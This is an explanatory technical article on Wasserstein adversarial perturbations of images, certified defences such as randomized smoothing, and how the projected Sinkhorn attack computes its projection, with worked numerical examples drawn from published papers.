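# Wasserstein adversarial perturbations of images and certified defences that add noise in flow space

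## What does it mean to certify an image classifier against small changes?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still see the same thing in it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes only the input at the time of use, not the trained model.

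A certificate is a proof that no sufficiently small change to a given picture will alter the label a classifier assigns it. Some defences against evasion have no such proof and have only withstood the attacks tried so far. Most certificates cover changes measured pixel by pixel. Since 2019, researchers have extended the idea to changes that move brightness across the picture, measured by the Wasserstein distance, using vocabulary and a main technique, randomized smoothing, taken from the pixel-by-pixel setting.

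### Measuring a small change

Each pixel value is a number between 0 and 1. An attack adds a list of changes, δ, to the picture, with one entry per pixel value. Most of the literature measures the size of δ with one of three norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute size of any entry. The Lp ball of radius r around a picture is the set of all pictures within distance r of it in the chosen norm.

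A radius means little unless one knows the norm. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an L2 radius of 1 allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness levels (the full range), ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. In L1, the one-pixel change has size 1 and the thousand-pixel change about 31. In L∞, the one-pixel change is the larger of the two, with size 1 compared with about 0.03.

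Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a limit of 8/255 per pixel as an example of the simple threat models that image research settled on. They describe robustness within an Lp ball as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. A classifier that fails inside a tiny ball is fragile, but one that passes may still fail on harmless-looking changes outside the ball.

### Attacks, and why surviving them proves little

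The standard way to look for an adversarial example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which assumes a white-box attacker, one with full knowledge of the model. The attacker computes how the loss, the error score that training reduces, responds to a small change in each pixel, then takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step takes the picture outside the allowed ball, the attacker projects it back by replacing it with the nearest picture inside. The attacker repeats this process until the label flips or they give up. Projection onto an L∞ ball clips each entry of δ to the limit, and projection onto an L2 ball shrinks δ to the permitted length, so both take almost no compute. With other sets of allowed changes, the projection can become the hard part of the attack.

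Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when each one is attacked. It is specific to the attack, norm and radius used.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Jha (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(fθ(x + δ), y) ]

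Here x is a training picture, y its label, fθ the network with parameters θ, and L the loss. In practice, the developer approximates the inner maximum by using PGD to attack each training picture, then adjusts the network to label the attacked version correctly. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ranked this as the most successful empirical defence, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still ranks it first.

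PGD may not find that inner maximum. The loss of a deep network has many local maxima as a function of the pixels, and gradient steps lead to a high point near the start that may not be the highest in the ball. When PGD fails on a picture, either the ball contains no adversarial example or PGD missed it, and we cannot tell which from the failed run. Adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the share of pictures for which the classifier is robust. Adding a better attack can lower this figure but never raise it.

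Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recount how adversarial training countered the early single-step attacks and how multi-step attacks followed. Defensive distillation countered those, but attackers then broke it as well. NIST notes more generally that developers have adopted many mitigations because they appear to work, without a proof of security, and that new attacks may undo them.

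### What a certificate adds

A certificate covers every image in the ball, so it holds whatever method the attacker uses, including PGD. For a whole test set, the corresponding measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which the certified radius is at least r. For a given classifier, norm and radius, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy (a lower bound) and adversarial accuracy (an upper bound). A wide gap between the two can mean a loose proof, a weak attack, or both.

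Most certification methods are conservative, so their guarantees can be loose. If a conservative method certifies an image, the ball around it contains no adversarial example, but the method may fail to certify an image that is safe. Exact methods always determine whether the ball contains an adversarial example, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had scaled past moderately sized networks of about 100,000 activations.

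Cullen and colleagues sort the main techniques into three families. Bound propagation tracks a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to check which outputs they can reach. It takes a lot of computing time and memory, and larger models need more of both. The second family limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. If the output score changes by at most K per unit of distance, and an image's score is m from the decision threshold, the label cannot change within a distance of m/K. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this approach in *LipNeXt*. It requires an architecture that keeps K small and known. Randomized smoothing, the third technique, does not have this requirement.

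### Randomized smoothing, step by step

The method starts from an ordinary network, called the base classifier. To label an image, it adds fresh random noise to each of many copies of the image, runs the base classifier on all of them and counts the labels. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often under the noise.

Changing the picture by δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. When the noise is large compared with δ, the old and new distributions of copies mostly overlap. The share of copies assigned to any one class can then change only by a limited amount, whatever the base classifier. If the top class starts with a large enough share, it provably keeps more than half after every shift up to a certain length, called the certified radius. The proof does not depend on the network's internals, so it applies to a base classifier of any size.

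The type of noise determines the norm in which the guarantee holds. Cohen and colleagues proved that Gaussian noise gives a guarantee in L2, and that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. Laplace noise, which Wasserstein smoothing uses, gives a guarantee in L1. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates radius formulas for these and several other distributions.

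What remains is a problem of statistics. Nobody can compute the exact share of noisy copies that a neural network assigns to a class, so one has to estimate it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues use two batches. A small one picks out the leading class, and a fresh, much larger one measures how often that class occurs. (Measuring on the batch that picked the winner would flatter the winner.)

Suppose that in the second batch the classifier labels 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". The observed share is 0.99, but the true share may be lower, because the count varies with the noise drawn. A standard binomial calculation shows with 99.9% confidence that the true share is at least about 0.9865. The radius formula uses this lower bound instead of 0.99. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, it gives an L2 radius of about 0.55.

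The number of copies matters as well as the share. If 99 of 100 copies had come out as "cat", the bound would drop to about 0.91 and the radius to about 0.34. If all 10,000 had come out as "cat", the bound would be 0.9993 and the radius 0.80, so the sample size limits the radius however easy the picture is. If only 5,100 of 10,000 had come out as "cat", the bound would be just under one half. "Cat" would have won the vote but might not hold a true majority, so the procedure would abstain, returning neither a label nor a radius.

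The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier. The base classifier, run once on a clean picture, may be as fragile as any other network. The guarantee also holds only at a stated confidence level. Cohen and colleagues set the permitted failure rate at 0.1% for each picture, which allows up to ten false certificates on average over a test set of 10,000 pictures. To reach that confidence, they used 100 noisy copies of each picture in the first batch and 100,000 in the second. This took 15 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes.

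Prediction requires far fewer copies than certification, but the classifier abstains more often when it uses fewer. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the class that truly leads the vote, but can force abstentions by bringing the vote close to a tie.

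Noise also reduces accuracy. A network trained only on clean pictures tends to fail on noisy ones, so developers train the base classifier on noisy copies. Even then, heavy noise removes detail that the label depends on. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at L2 radius 0.5. To certify any pictures at radius 3, they raised the standard deviation to 1.0. Ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at radius 3 was 12%.

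An image's nearest adversarial example may lie well beyond its certified radius R. On correctly classified ImageNet pictures with a certified radius, a PGD-style attack on the smoothed classifier found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of them and within 2R for 53%. For the other 47%, the nearest adversarial example may be more than 2R away, or the attack may have been too weak to find a closer one.

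### Where certified defences stand now

Rando and colleagues call robustness to Lp-bounded changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress in tested, as opposed to certified, robustness has levelled off in recent years on RobustBench, the public leaderboard of adversarial accuracy.

Certified accuracy has kept rising, especially at small radii. The largest CIFAR-10 network of Hu and colleagues, trained with additional synthetic images, correctly labels 92.7% of clean test images. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at 108/255 (about 0.42). On ImageNet, their best model, which has two billion parameters, reaches 22.4% at radius 1, while the earlier network they compare it with reaches 14.2%.

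Cohen and colleagues had already reported 37% at that radius in 2019 with randomized smoothing, on a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures. The two results are not fully comparable, because the certificates of Hu and colleagues are deterministic, while those from randomized smoothing rely on sampling and hold with 99.9% confidence. Still, randomized smoothing has achieved considerably higher certified accuracy on large pictures than deterministic methods have.

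Researchers are now trying to improve the noise used in smoothing and reduce the computation it requires. Hong and colleagues give different pixels different amounts of noise and report relative gains in certified accuracy of up to 182.6% at large radii. *RRISE* (2026) replaces the thousands of noisy evaluations per image with a single pass through a second network that estimates the radius, and reports certified accuracy close to that of full sampling.

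The sharpest criticism is that people can mistake a certificate for evidence that a label is right, when it only bounds the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a useless classifier that assigns every picture the same class with probability 0.75 and so gets a certificate for every picture. Similarly, a picture that an attacker has already altered can have a valid certificate for its wrong label. Benchmarks avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the true labels, but someone running a deployed system does not.

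Cullen and colleagues also observe that current radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible changes, and that an Lp certificate is unlikely to cover geometric changes such as rotations or shifts. They call for certificates that fit the specific threat, including threats that no Lp norm describes.

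## What is a Wasserstein perturbation of an image?

A Wasserstein perturbation is a change to an image that keeps the Wasserstein distance between the old and new versions within a set limit. This distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures how much brightness moves and how far. Sliding a photograph one pixel to the right moves its brightness only one pixel and leaves it looking the same. An Lp norm counts the slide as a large change because it compares the old and new values at each position, and along a sharp edge the slide can turn a white pixel black. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed the Wasserstein threat model in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*.

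### Images as mass

A greyscale image with n pixels can be treated as a probability distribution over pixel positions. Dividing each pixel value by the sum of all n values gives numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. Each number is the mass of its pixel, which is largest for white pixels and zero for black ones.

Let x and y be two images in this form. A transport plan is a table Π with n rows and n columns, in which the entry Πij is the mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. Row i must add up to xi, because all the mass at pixel i goes somewhere, even if it stays put. Column j must add up to yj, because the arriving mass has to produce the second image. A cost matrix C of the same shape gives the price Cij of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. Leaving mass in place costs nothing. The Wasserstein distance, W1, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

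W1(x, y) = min over Π ≥ 0 of Σij Πij Cij, subject to Σj Πij = xi for every i and Σi Πij = yj for every j

At least one valid plan always exists. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) gives the example Πij = xi·yj, which spreads the mass of each pixel of x over all of y in proportion to y's pixel values. This plan is usually wasteful because it moves mass across the image even when x and y are identical.

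Both the cost and the conditions are linear in the entries of Π, so this is a linear program. A solver can find its global optimum, whereas PGD may stop at a local one. However, the program's size makes it hard to solve. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a full transport plan has 784 × 784 entries, or about 615,000. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) attacks ImageNet pictures, for which a full plan has billions of entries.

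The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images whose W1 distance from x is at most ε. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, close gaps in the original definition by explicitly requiring that the total brightness before normalization stay the same and that every pixel value stay between 0 and 1. The ball is convex with or without these conditions. If two images lie in it, so does their average, because averaging their transport plans gives a valid plan whose transport cost is the average of the two.

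### The price of a move

The cost matrix depends on the ground distance, which is the chosen measure of distance between two pixel positions. For a move of a pixels sideways and b pixels up or down, the L1 ground distance is |a| + |b|, the length of a path made only of horizontal and vertical steps. The L2 ground distance is √(a² + b²), the length of a straight line. The two are equal for a purely horizontal or vertical move and differ most for a diagonal one. For example, a move of one pixel right and one pixel down has length 2 in L1 and about 1.41 in L2.

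The ratio never exceeds √2. Squaring |a| + |b| gives a² + b² + 2|a||b|, and 2|a||b| is at most a² + b², so the square of the L1 distance is at most twice the square of the L2 distance. This bound holds for every move in a plan, and so for the plan's total cost. W1 with the L1 ground distance is therefore at least as large as W1 with the L2 ground distance, and at most √2 times as large.

The choice of ground distance matters when comparing attacks with certificates. Wong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use the L2 distance in their attacks, while Levine and Feizi derive their certificate for the L1 distance. To compare the two, Levine and Feizi divide their certified radii by √2. The resulting radii are valid for L2 but can understate the true radius, since mass that moves only along a row or column travels the same distance under both measures.

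The "1" in W1 means that the cost of moving mass grows in proportion to the distance moved, whichever of these ground distances is used. In the 2-Wasserstein distance, the cost matrix holds squared ground distances, so moving mass ten pixels costs a hundred times as much as moving it one pixel. The ground distances are also separate from the L1 and L2 norms of the previous section, which do not depend on where the pixels are.

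A colour image has red, green and blue channels. The published attacks move mass only within a channel, so red can move to a neighbouring pixel but cannot become green. Levine and Feizi scale the image so that the three channels together have mass 1, then add the channels' transport costs. Hu, Salman and colleagues instead scale each channel to mass 1 and add the three distances. Papers that report a radius for colour images therefore need to state which definition they use. Under either definition, an attacker can create coloured fringes by moving red without green, but cannot tint the whole image.

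### A shift and a greying compared

Wong and colleagues use a six-pixel image to show how the Wasserstein distance differs from the L∞ distance. Shifting the image one pixel to the right changes each pixel by the maximum amount, so the L∞ distance is large, but the Wasserstein distance is small because the mass moves only one pixel. Making every pixel greyer changes each value only slightly, so the L∞ distance is small, but the Wasserstein distance is large because mass from the left has to move halfway across the image.

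We can check the pattern on a row of six pixels with values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first three are white and the last three are black. The values sum to 3, so each white pixel holds a third of the mass.

In one dimension, you can compute W1 by adding up the net mass that crosses each border between adjacent pixels, a method Levine and Feizi also use. For example, if the mass to the left of a border adds up to 2/3 before the change and 1/3 after it, a net mass of 1/3 must cross that border, whatever the plan.

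For the shift to 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, a third of the mass crosses each of the first three borders, so W1 is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Moving all the mass by one pixel gives this total, and so does moving only the leftmost white pixel, which holds a third of the mass, three pixels to the right. The optimal plan is therefore not always unique, although the distance is.

The greying lowers each white pixel by 0.4 and raises each black pixel by 0.4. The net amounts of mass crossing the five borders are 0.4 times 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 1.2, equivalent to moving 40% of the mass three pixels.

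| Change to the row 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | New row | L∞ distance | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift one pixel to the right | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grey every pixel by 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The gap widens as the image gets larger. In a row of 28 pixels, the width of an MNIST image, with one half white and the other black, the one-pixel shift still has a W1 of 1. Greying every pixel by only 0.1 has a W1 of 1.4, because a tenth of the mass has to move 14 pixels.

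Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way never changes the Lp distance between them, but it can change W1 a great deal. Greying every pixel of the striped row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 by 0.4 gives the same Lp distances as it did for the row with two solid halves. W1 drops from 1.2 to 0.4, because each white pixel now has a black neighbour to receive its mass.

### What a radius means in pixels

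With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can move 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, 5% by two pixels, 1% by ten, or any combination with the same total of mass times distance.

How many pixels a share of the mass represents depends on how bright the image is. Programmers commonly normalize MNIST with a mean pixel value of about 0.131. Over 784 pixels, this gives an average digit the brightness of about 102 fully white pixels. With a radius of 0.1, an attacker can move about ten of these pixels by one position each, or one of them by ten positions.

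CIFAR-10 images are much brighter overall. Each has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values with a mean of about 0.473, for a total of about 1,450 units. The same radius of 0.1 therefore allows about 145 units to move by one pixel. The radii that Wu and colleagues test on CIFAR-10, from 0.001 to 0.005, correspond to about 1.5 to 7 units. Radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, because moving one fully bright value to a neighbouring pixel is a Wasserstein distance of about 0.01 on an average MNIST digit and 0.0007 on an average CIFAR-10 image.

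The absolute budget also varies between images, because Wu and colleagues write it as ε times the image's total brightness. A digit with half the total brightness gives the attacker half the budget. Hu, Salman and colleagues report radii multiplied by the number of pixels, so their figure of 100 on MNIST is a radius of 100/784, or about 0.13.

### How well the distance fits harmless changes

Wong and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein distance naturally covers familiar manipulations such as translation, rotation, scaling and distortion. Measurements by Hu, Salman and colleagues give this some support. They shifted, rotated and blurred all the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that W1 grew roughly in line with the strength of the change. Shifts of 5%, 10% and 20% of the image width gave average W1 distances of 1.0, 2.2 and 4.2 on MNIST. The L2 distances for the same shifts were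 5.2, 8.1 and 10.3, so making the shift four times larger only about doubled the L2 distance. One would expect this for thin strokes, because once a stroke no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further does not increase the L2 distance.

Limiting the Wasserstein distance also restricts some changes that look artificial. An L∞ attack on a digit typically adds scattered grey to the black background. In a Wasserstein attack, any brightness added to the background has to be moved there from a stroke, and the distance increases the farther it moves.

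Wong and colleagues also report that their perturbations follow the shapes in the picture, but this seems to come from their approximation and not from the Wasserstein ball itself. Their algorithm solves the transport problem approximately by adding an entropy term, which favours plans that spread mass widely. Wu and colleagues found that with little or no entropy term, the perturbations became sparse and moved only a few pixels. When they strengthened the term, the image-like shapes came back.

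A larger problem is that the balls in use are too small to contain most of the harmless changes that motivate the model. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by five degrees moves it an average W1 distance of 0.8. This is eight times the 0.1 radius that Wong and colleagues highlight for that dataset, and 160 times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in Wu and colleagues' main tests.

To test whether robustness carries over in practice, Hu, Salman and colleagues trained networks on their own Wasserstein attacks and compared them with ordinary networks on shifted, rotated and blurred images. The blur settings are the width of the blurring window in pixels, and each pair of accuracies lists the ordinary network first.

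| Change | W1, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST (%) | W1, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 / 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 / 84.4 |
| Shift by 5% of width | 1.0 | 97.8 / 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 / 84.0 |
| Shift by 20% of width | 4.2 | 48.3 / 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 / 81.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 / 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 / 82.8 |
| Rotation by 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 / 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 / 70.6 |
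| Blur, 3 pixels | 0.3 | 98.6 / 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 / 69.5 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 1.6 | 62.4 / 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 / 24.7 |

On CIFAR-10, Wasserstein training clearly helped with blur and somewhat with the larger rotation. In most other cases it made results worse, largely because the trained networks were less accurate to begin with.

Hu, Salman and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the training protects only within a small radius, in which case better defences would eventually cover the natural changes. The other is that the ball contains too much. In a real shift or rotation, neighbouring bits of brightness move together, whereas a Wasserstein attacker may send each bit in its own direction, so a defence has to cover all those scattered movements to cover the smooth ones. They suggest limiting the attacker to smooth movements, for example by capping how much the directions and lengths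 of the moves vary within a plan. However, their cap is not convex, so it does not fit the existing algorithms. They also note that training on shifted and rotated copies is already effective for someone who cares only about shifts and rotations.

Increasing the radius does not remove the limit imposed by conservation of mass. As Wu and colleagues state, the Wasserstein distance is defined only between images of equal total mass. The threat model therefore excludes a longer exposure, a passing cloud, a shadow across part of a road sign or a black sticker on it. It also excludes some geometric changes. Shifting part of an object out of the frame loses mass, and enlarging a white digit adds mass unless the digit dims as it grows.

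The Wasserstein ball is thus better seen as a complement to the Lp balls than a replacement for them. Brightening every pixel by 1/255 keeps an image within a tiny L∞ ball but moves it outside every mass-conserving Wasserstein ball, however large. Shifting a white digit on a black background by one pixel gives a W1 distance of 1 and the largest possible L∞ distance. Someone worried about both changes needs a guarantee for each.

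### Wasserstein balls around a dataset

Some researchers use the Wasserstein distance to certify against lighting changes, but they measure it between probability distributions over images. In this work on distributional robustness, the mass is probability instead of brightness and sits on whole images instead of pixels, so the ground distance compares one image with another. The ball surrounds the data distribution, and a guarantee concerns average performance over that distribution, not the label of a single image.

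An early example is *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018). Wong and colleagues distinguish their threat model from it by noting that Sinha and colleagues perturb the data distribution, whereas their own model perturbs each example.

*Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) bounds how far a classifier's accuracy can fall when the data distribution shifts by a given Wasserstein distance. Its certificates cover visible changes in colour, brightness and saturation. The paper contrasts its distance between data distributions with the distance between images used in earlier work by two of its authors, Levine and Feizi. The budget is an average over the data, so with a budget of 0.1 an attacker may leave nine images in ten untouched and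 change the tenth by 1.

Two papers continue this line of work. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, briefly retrain networks that already resist ordinary L∞ attacks, using an attacker whose perturbations are limited in average size. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, search for the nearby distribution on which a classifier makes the most errors. They also prove that one classifier can have a lower worst-case training loss than another but a far higher worst-case error rate. Both papers measure the distance between two images with an Lp norm, so in their threat models, moving brightness a short way across a picture counts as no smaller a change than moving it a long way.

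## How does the projected Sinkhorn attack work, and what did it break?

Wong and colleagues designed the projected Sinkhorn algorithm so that projected gradient descent could work inside a Wasserstein ball. The gradient step is ordinary and raises or lowers every pixel value by 0.1, depending on the sign of the gradient. The projection is difficult, so the 2019 algorithm computes it approximately.

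### Why projecting onto a Wasserstein ball is hard

Let x be the original picture, scaled to mass 1, and let w be the picture after the gradient step, on the same scale. The projection of w is the picture z inside the ball that is nearest to w in the ordinary L2 norm. For an L2 or L∞ ball, a short formula gives z. For a Wasserstein ball there is no such formula, because z belongs to the ball only if some transport plan turns x into z at a cost of at most ε. The search for z therefore has to include a search for a plan:

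minimize over z ≥ 0 and Π ≥ 0: ½‖w − z‖²

subject to Σj Πij = xi for every i, Σi Πij = zj for every j, and Σij Πij Cij ≤ ε

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear conditions. It is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum, but its size is a problem. A picture with n pixels has n unknowns in z and n² in Π, and the attack needs a new projection after every gradient step. With up to 200 steps on each of the 10,000 MNIST test pictures, an attacker might have to solve two million programs, each with more than 600,000 unknowns.

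### Entropy and Sinkhorn scaling

The shortcut came from Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, who had sped up a simpler task, computing the transport distance between two known images. For images with d pixels, the running time of exact solvers grew at least as fast as d³ log d, and one distance between images of a few hundred pixels could take more than a few seconds. Cuturi subtracted a multiple of the plan's entropy from the transport cost:

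minimize Σij Πij Cij − (1/λ) H(Π), where H(Π) = −Σij Πij log Πij

A plan has higher entropy when it spreads its mass more evenly over the entries of the table. The exact problem always has a very sparse optimal plan, with at most 2d − 1 non-zero entries out of d², but the entropy term pushes the solution towards a more even spread. A large λ makes this term weak and brings the solution close to an exact optimum.

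In return, each entry of the solution is a product of three factors, Πij = ui · exp(−λCij) · vj, with one number ui for each row and one number vj for each column. The middle factor is known in advance, so only 2d numbers remain to be found. Sinkhorn scaling, also known as the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, finds them by renormalizing the rows and columns in turn, as *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) describes. It multiplies each row by the number that makes it sum to the mass of the corresponding pixel in the first image, then does the same for the columns and the second image. Fixing the columns disturbs the rows, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the sums converge.

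For example, one image might have masses 0.6 and 0.4 on two adjacent pixels, and a second image 0.3 and 0.7. The optimal plan moves 0.3 from the first pixel to the second, so W1 is 0.3. If exp(−λ) is 0.1, the starting table has 1 in the entries for staying put and 0.1 in the entries for moving. Scaling the rows to 0.6 and 0.4 gives column sums of about 0.58 and 0.42, instead of 0.3 and 0.7. Scaling the columns corrects this but leaves row sums of about 0.37 and 0.63. After more rounds, the table settles on a plan that moves 0.304 to the right and 0.004 to the left, for a total transport cost of 0.308. The plan includes the small leftward flow because it raises the entropy, although it doesn't help turn one image into the other.

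In Cuturi's timings on large problems, this method was more than 100,000 times faster than exact solvers on the same processor. On MNIST digits, the distances computed from its transport plans stayed about 10% above the true distance even when the entropy term was weak. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) later proved in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* that Sinkhorn scaling can approximate the distance in time nearly proportional to n², the number of entries in the cost matrix.

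### The projection with an entropy term

Ordinary Sinkhorn scaling needs both images in advance, whereas in a projection the second image, z, is the thing to be found. Wong and colleagues added the entropy term to the quadratic program, keeping all its conditions:

minimize over z ≥ 0 and Π ≥ 0: (λ/2)‖w − z‖² + Σij Πij log Πij

As in Cuturi's problem, a larger λ gives the entropy less influence. They set λ to 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10.

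They then solved the dual problem, which replaces the unknown plan with one multiplier for each condition. A multiplier acts as a price for breaking its condition. There is an αi for each row sum, a βj for each column sum and a single ψ ≥ 0 for the transport budget. The dual is to maximize

g(α, β, ψ) = −‖β‖²/(2λ) − ψε + Σi αi xi + Σj βj wj − Σij exp(αi) exp(−ψCij − 1) exp(βj)

Its maximum equals the minimum of the original problem, and it has 2n + 1 unknowns. For an MNIST picture, that is 1,569 unknowns in place of about 615,000. Given the multipliers, the plan follows directly:

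Πij = exp(αi) · exp(−ψCij − 1) · exp(βj)

This has the same three-factor form as Cuturi's solution, except that ψ replaces the fixed λ in the middle factor. A higher ψ makes that factor shrink faster with distance, so the plan moves less mass over long distances. The ψ that makes the plan fit the budget isn't known in advance, so the algorithm finds it along with α and β, updating one group of multipliers at a time while holding the others fixed.

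**The α update rescales the rows.** Row i of the plan has to add up to xi. Setting the derivative of g with respect to αi to zero gives

exp(αi) = xi / Σj exp(−ψCij − 1) exp(βj)

This is the row step of ordinary Sinkhorn scaling.

**The β update adjusts the columns and the projected picture together.** At the optimum, zj = wj − βj/λ, so changing βj changes both the sum of column j and the value which that sum has to match. Write sj for Σi exp(αi) exp(−ψCij − 1), the sum of column j before its own scaling factor. The update must then solve

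wj − βj/λ = sj exp(βj)

Here βj appears both inside and outside an exponential, and ordinary algebra cannot isolate it. The Lambert W function can. It is the inverse of the function u·exp(u), so W(a) is the number u for which u·exp(u) = a. (It has no connection with the Wasserstein distance, despite the letter.) The solution is

βj = λwj − W(λ sj exp(λwj))

Substituting this into the expression for zj gives zj = W(λ sj exp(λwj))/λ. Because W is positive for positive inputs, no pixel of z can be negative, even where the gradient step pushed w below zero.

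A computer has to evaluate W with an iterative root-finding method, once for every pixel in every round. Wu and colleagues found that this took 26% of each round's running time on MNIST and 32% on ImageNet.

**The ψ update corrects the transport cost.** The derivative of g with respect to ψ is the cost of the current plan minus the budget ε. No formula gives the ψ at which this difference is zero, so the algorithm takes one Newton step towards it, dividing the difference by the local curvature of g:

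ψ ← ψ + (Σij Πij Cij − ε) / Σij Πij Cij²

ψ goes up when the plan's transport cost is more than ε, which makes long moves rarer, and goes down, but never below zero, when the cost is less than ε.

The algorithm repeats the three updates until g stops improving. The projected picture is then z = w − β/λ, so the projection lowers pixel j by βj/λ. The attacker multiplies z by the original picture's total brightness, clips values to the range from 0 to 1, and takes the next gradient step. In tests by Wu and colleagues with the original settings, a projection took between 80 and 92 rounds on MNIST and about 33 on CIFAR-10.

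### Local transport plans

Even in the dual, each round has to sum over all n² pairs of pixels. Wong and colleagues reduced this computation by allowing mass to move from each pixel only within the k × k square centred on it. They chose k = 5, so mass from a pixel has at most 25 possible destinations, including the pixel itself. The computation per round falls from O(n²) to O(nk²), which is linear in the number of pixels for fixed k. On MNIST, the number of entries in the transport plan drops from about 615,000 to at most 19,600, a factor of 31. For a 224 by 224 colour ImageNet image, it drops from about 23 billion to under four million.

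A local plan is still a transport plan, so this restriction cannot let the attacker leave the Wasserstein ball, but it can put some images in the ball out of reach. With 5 × 5 plans, mass can travel at most two pixels in each direction, so the attacker cannot shift an image by more than two pixels, as Hu, Salman and colleagues point out. The attacker also cannot move 1% of the mass ten pixels, although a radius of 0.1 would permit it. The restriction probably matters little at a radius of 0.1, which leaves room for many short moves, and more at the radii of 1 or 2 that Wong and colleagues allowed on MNIST.

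### Why the attack is valid but may be weak

The projection is approximate, but its output stays inside the Wasserstein ball because the entropy term changes only the objective and leaves the constraints of the exact program in place. Any z that satisfies those constraints has a plan that turns x into z with a transport cost of at most ε, so W1, the minimum transport cost over all plans, is also at most ε. Because of the approximation, the returned image may not be the one in the ball nearest to w, but if the classifier misclassifies it, it is still a valid adversarial example for that radius.

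This argument applies to z before clipping. Hu, Salman and colleagues showed that clipping can push a picture out of the ball, although it rarely does so in this attack, which often uses less than half its budget. Wu and colleagues add that clipping discards mass, which leaves the distance undefined. In a batch of 100 MNIST pictures attacked at radius 0.5, they found pixel values as high as 1.47 before clipping. In the worst picture, 3.6% of the mass lay above the limit of 1.

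The unused budget is a more serious problem for anyone using the attack to measure robustness. Consider two adjacent pixels that each hold a mass of 0.5. A plan that sends 0.1 from each to the other has a transport cost of 0.2 and a higher entropy than a plan that moves nothing, but the picture does not change, so W1 is zero. A high-entropy plan contains many such exchanges. They count towards the limit ε, so the plan can reach the limit while the picture barely changes. In the same batch of MNIST pictures, the average exact distance between the attacked and original pictures was only 0.11, although the limit was 0.5.

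Exchanges between neighbouring pixels are also why these perturbations trace the outlines of objects. Wu and colleagues explain that in an area of even brightness, neighbouring pixels send each other similar amounts, so the flows cancel. At an edge, the bright side sends more than it receives, which produces a net flow into the dark side.

Wu and colleagues isolated the projection error using two random 400-pixel pictures, 0.797 apart. They projected the first onto a ball of radius 1.0 around the second. An exact projection would have left the first picture unchanged, because it was already inside the ball. With the strongest entropy term they tried, projected Sinkhorn returned a picture only 0.356 from the second. With the weakest term that did not cause numerical errors, the distance was 0.555, but the algorithm needed 197 rounds instead of 21.

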